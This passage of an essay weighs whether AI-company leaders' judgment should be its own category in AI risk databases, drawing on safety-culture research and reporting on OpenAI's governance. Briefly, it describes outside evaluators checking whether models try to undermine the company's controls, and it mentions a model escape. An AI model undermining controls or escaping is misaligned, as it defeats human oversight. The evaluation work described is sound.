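Dobbe treats Boeing in roughly this way. He writes that competition drove the company to bypass certain checks on how the 737 MAX's new engines would affect the autopilot. He describes Boeing's culture as a "breeding ground for irresponsible decisions" and recommends a strong safety culture, with leaders who maintain it. Although he mentions the decision, most of his advice is about culture.

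The objection is right about prevention. Nobody can give a chief executive better judgment, so the practical remedy is often a committee, a veto or a law. But knowing what would have prevented a harm doesn't tell us what caused it. A seat belt can save someone hit by a drunk driver, yet a coroner who recorded only the missing seat belt would leave out the drunk driving.

A safeguard also depends on somebody's judgment. If a board adopts a rule against releasing any model with more than a 10% risk of catastrophe, it has a safeguard, but releasing a model with a 5% risk complies with it. A critic could call for another rule about who sets the limit, and then one about who appoints those people, but eventually someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

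Leaders can also weaken safeguards. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker* in which a former OpenAI researcher said that Altman tended to set up governance structures that constrained him "on paper" and later get around them. This is one critic's account, and Altman has rejected similar accusations. If the account is accurate, another committee would not have helped much unless it had been harder to get around than the previous ones.

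### Judging ethics without agreeing on ethics

A forecast can be checked against evidence, but no similar test exists for an ethical error. People who hold different moral theories would disagree about the 5% release even if the directors' figures were right. Two sensible coders might therefore fill in a database field for ethical misjudgment differently, and the entries would reflect the coders' own views more than the boards' judgment.

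Existing safety categories have a milder form of this problem. Dobbe calls safety itself a "deeply normative concept" that people in different cultures and organizations understand differently. An inspector who calls a plant unsafe relies on a view about how much danger workers should have to accept. We notice this less because people have argued about factory safety for a long time and settled on some standards.

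Investigators could also ask narrower questions that don't require a complete moral theory:

- Did the leaders consider who would bear the risk?
- Did those people, or anyone who represented them, have a say?
- Did the leaders count harm to outsiders, or only harm to the company?
- Would they have accepted the same reasoning from a rival?

Directors who call a 5% risk acceptable for their own model but reckless for a competitor's may be biased, or they may have good reason to think that only the competitor had a safer alternative.

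These questions would expose the company whose hacking tool endangered small hospitals, since its leaders gave the hospitals' interests no weight. They would help less with the case of the sincere board, whose directors thought hard about people outside the company and decided to risk those people's lives anyway. A coder could mark that decision as "disputed" and note that nobody at risk had agreed to it. That wouldn't satisfy everyone, but it would keep the disagreement on record instead of classifying the case as weak culture.

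### Blame and silence

Nancy Leveson's last lesson, as Dobbe presents it, is that "blame is the enemy of safety". People who expect an investigator to punish someone will protect themselves and their colleagues. Dobbe lists fear, confusing forms and a lack of follow-up among the common reasons staff don't use reporting systems. A category that names leaders could add to that fear, since leaders control many of the records and most careers inside a company.

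A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily doubt can arise. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the company dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak said managers told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR had been his job. Mikita Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked secrets, which he denied. Jasmine Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

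OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The remaining employees can't easily find out who is right. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so staff may hesitate to raise a concern even if OpenAI's account is true.

This supports Leveson's point about fear, but it doesn't show that investigators should avoid naming leaders. The people who lost their jobs were employees whom managers could dismiss. Protection from blame makes the most sense for a technician who admits a mistake that others can learn from, and it shouldn't extend to the executives the technician fears.

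Dobbe's answer is a "Just Culture", an idea from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. An organization handles accidents and risky acts through a process that is separate from performance reviews, explains how it reaches its judgments, and allows appeals. It then decides who takes part, so that people who understand the work are included, and who chooses them, so that senior management doesn't control the outcome. Most of this could apply to a board, but the participants would have to come from outside the company because nobody inside it is independent of the directors.

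An investigation could also separate learning from punishment. One group would establish what the directors knew and how they reasoned, and a court would decide later whether to punish anyone. The directors would speak openly to that group only if the court couldn't use what they said. After a disaster that killed thousands of people, a legislature might reasonably refuse to promise that.

It also helps to classify decisions rather than people. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports AI researcher Timnit Gebru's argument that the chief executives of AI companies are the real existential risk. Goodman's summary adds that the companies are attempting "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit themselves, when they should be liable under existing laws. Holding them liable for particular acts is a practical demand. But a risk register that lists only "chief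 executives" gives an investigator no decision to examine, and a company could replace its chief executive without changing any of his decisions.

### A category too broad to use

Humans choose to build AI, so one could trace almost any AI disaster to somebody's judgment. Dai's heading covers both a dictator and a careless engineer, and Kendiukhov's examples range from a government ministry to a faulty coding tool. A regulator told only that the cause was "human misjudgment" would not know how to respond.

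The definitions of a leader and of the two kinds of misjudgment make the category much smaller. It would include only decisions by leaders, and each entry would identify the decision, its date and the alternatives available at the time. It would exclude the reversed reward, the deleted emails and the hacker who misuses a model, though it might include the decision to release that model. It would clearly include the ministry's order.

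It would be better to record whether each decision passes the compliance test than to narrow the category further by excluding those that fail. A chief executive who orders staff to skip a required test has caused a procedural lapse, but he has also shown bad judgment, so his decision should stay in the category.

The value of a separate category for leaders' judgment depends largely on whether lapses, strategic errors and ethical errors need different remedies, because even a narrow category can be useless if every entry leads to the same recommendation.

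### Different failures, different remedies

| Failure | Main remedies | What the remedies leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural lapse | Testing, security, automatic shutdown | Whether the company should do the dangerous work at all |
| Strategic misjudgment | Better information, outside evaluators, protected dissent | What leaders do when they understand the danger |
| Ethical misjudgment | Consent, divided authority, reversible steps | How much risk is acceptable, and who may represent the public |

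OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face mostly addressed lapses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. This large commitment should make an escape less likely, but leaders still have to decide which experiments are worth that risk.

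At the same event, Altman said that he didn't know whether Anthropic develops AI safely and that "they also don't really know what we're doing". He called for shared safety standards and more transparency between competitors. He spoke the day before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, so he had a commercial reason to raise doubts about the company, but it is plausible that neither company really knows what the other is doing.

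Better information could reverse the hypothetical board's decision. The board's 9% estimate of the risk from refusing assumes that the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the companies shared test results showing that the chance was only 4%, the risk from refusing would fall to 3.6% (90% of 4%). The directors should then refuse, since their own model carries a 5% risk. Sharing could also make things worse if the directors learned that the rival was further ahead than they had thought.

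Outside evaluators are another source of information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16, 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to undermine the company's controls, whether tests can provoke models into doing so, whether any have tried it during internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

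OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements also focus on models and safeguards. None of Apollo's four questions is about how OpenAI's leaders decide what to train or release, although Apollo's answers might show whether those leaders had good evidence.

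Ethical error needs remedies that don't depend on leaders changing their minds. Consent is the most direct, but a company can't ask millions of people for permission, so in practice a legislature or regulator would have to decide on their behalf. Dobbe wants vulnerable people to take part when designers decide what a system must never do. That is easier for a welfare system, whose users officials can identify, than for a model that could harm almost anyone.

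Divided authority is more practical. Suppose a board and an outside body with a veto each wrongly approve 30% of reckless releases. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 9% of reckless releases. But if each also wrongly rejects 20% of sound releases, together they will block 36% of them. The protection is much weaker if both bodies rely on the same advisers, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

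Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, told *The New Yorker* that "we need institutions worthy of the power they wield". A 2018 reply to Dai proposed giving very wise people more influence and changing institutions so that they corrupt people's values less. Murati's approach seems safer, because the human safety problem is that we may not be able to recognize who would stay wise after gaining power.

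Even a good institution needs accurate information. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, who later voted to dismiss him, asked for the documents and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. If nobody had checked, even a board with a veto would have had no reason to use it.

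Reversible steps limit the damage when everyone is wrong. Leveson recommends giving operators incremental control, so that they can act in small steps and notice an error before its consequences become unacceptable. A board could do the same. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would certainly cause a catastrophe after a full release. The board starts with a limited trial, in which such a flaw has a 60% chance of being found harmlessly, a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe anyway and a 30% chance of going unnoticed. The total risk falls from 5% to 2%. The people exposed to that 2% still haven't agreed to it, and the company can't reverse a release if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

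These remedies can also conflict. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly and warns that measures against one may make another more likely. If a government restricts powerful models to itself and a few trusted companies, fewer criminals can misuse them, but much more depends on the judgment of the people it trusts. Someone who thinks only about misuse may overlook that risk.

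### Three ways to record judgment

The least disruptive option is to widen the category of organizational risk. Its definition would explicitly include informed decisions by executives and directors, with at least one example in which every test was complete and nobody hid anything. This would partly restore the original idea of safety culture, which covered senior managers too. Companies and auditors could keep their existing systems, and the category would reflect how decisions usually result from an organization's incentives and habits. However, people might continue to respond with training and hotlines, and the category would still fit heads of state badly.

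A separate category would make leaders' judgment harder to ignore. Researchers would have a reason to study the scenarios that Kendiukhov thinks they neglect, and a company that had to fill in a section on its leaders' judgment would have to discuss more than its servers. The category would cover heads of state as easily as chief executives. But most disasters have several causes. If a board releases a model because it fears a rival, and terrorists use it to make a pathogen, the case belongs under competition, misuse and judgment. A scheme that allows only one category per case would leave out either the board's role or the terrorists'.

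Judgment could instead be an additional entry for every risk, whatever its main category. The pathogen attack would still be classed as misuse, but the record would also show that a board had approved the release, what it knew, and whether its error was strategic, ethical or disputed. The MIT repository already classifies cause and harm separately, so the structure is familiar. This option loses the least information, but it is the hardest for coders, who usually have news reports rather than board minutes and would have to mark many entries "unknown". Some coders might also invent a contribution from the board because the form had a space for one. And no particular team or regulator would be responsible for a cause listed under every risk.

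The table shows how each option might record the hypothetical board's decision, supposing that this attack followed.

| Option | Likely record | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen organizational risk | Organizational failure: informed approval of a dangerous release | Works with existing audits and policies | Directs attention back to culture and procedure |
| Add a category | Leaders' judgment: strategic or ethical error, possibly disputed | Makes the decision hard to overlook | Overlaps with competition and misuse |
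| Record judgment across categories | Misuse, with a contributing decision by the board | Keeps both the attack and the decision | Needs evidence that coders often lack |

Whether leaders' judgment needs its own category depends partly on who is using the scheme. A database of thousands of incidents could add a field for leaders' decisions without reorganizing its existing categories, and entries marked "unknown" would at least show how often the evidence is missing. A company assessing its own risks might need a separate heading, because otherwise the staff who write the assessment would have to volunteer criticism of the people who approve it.
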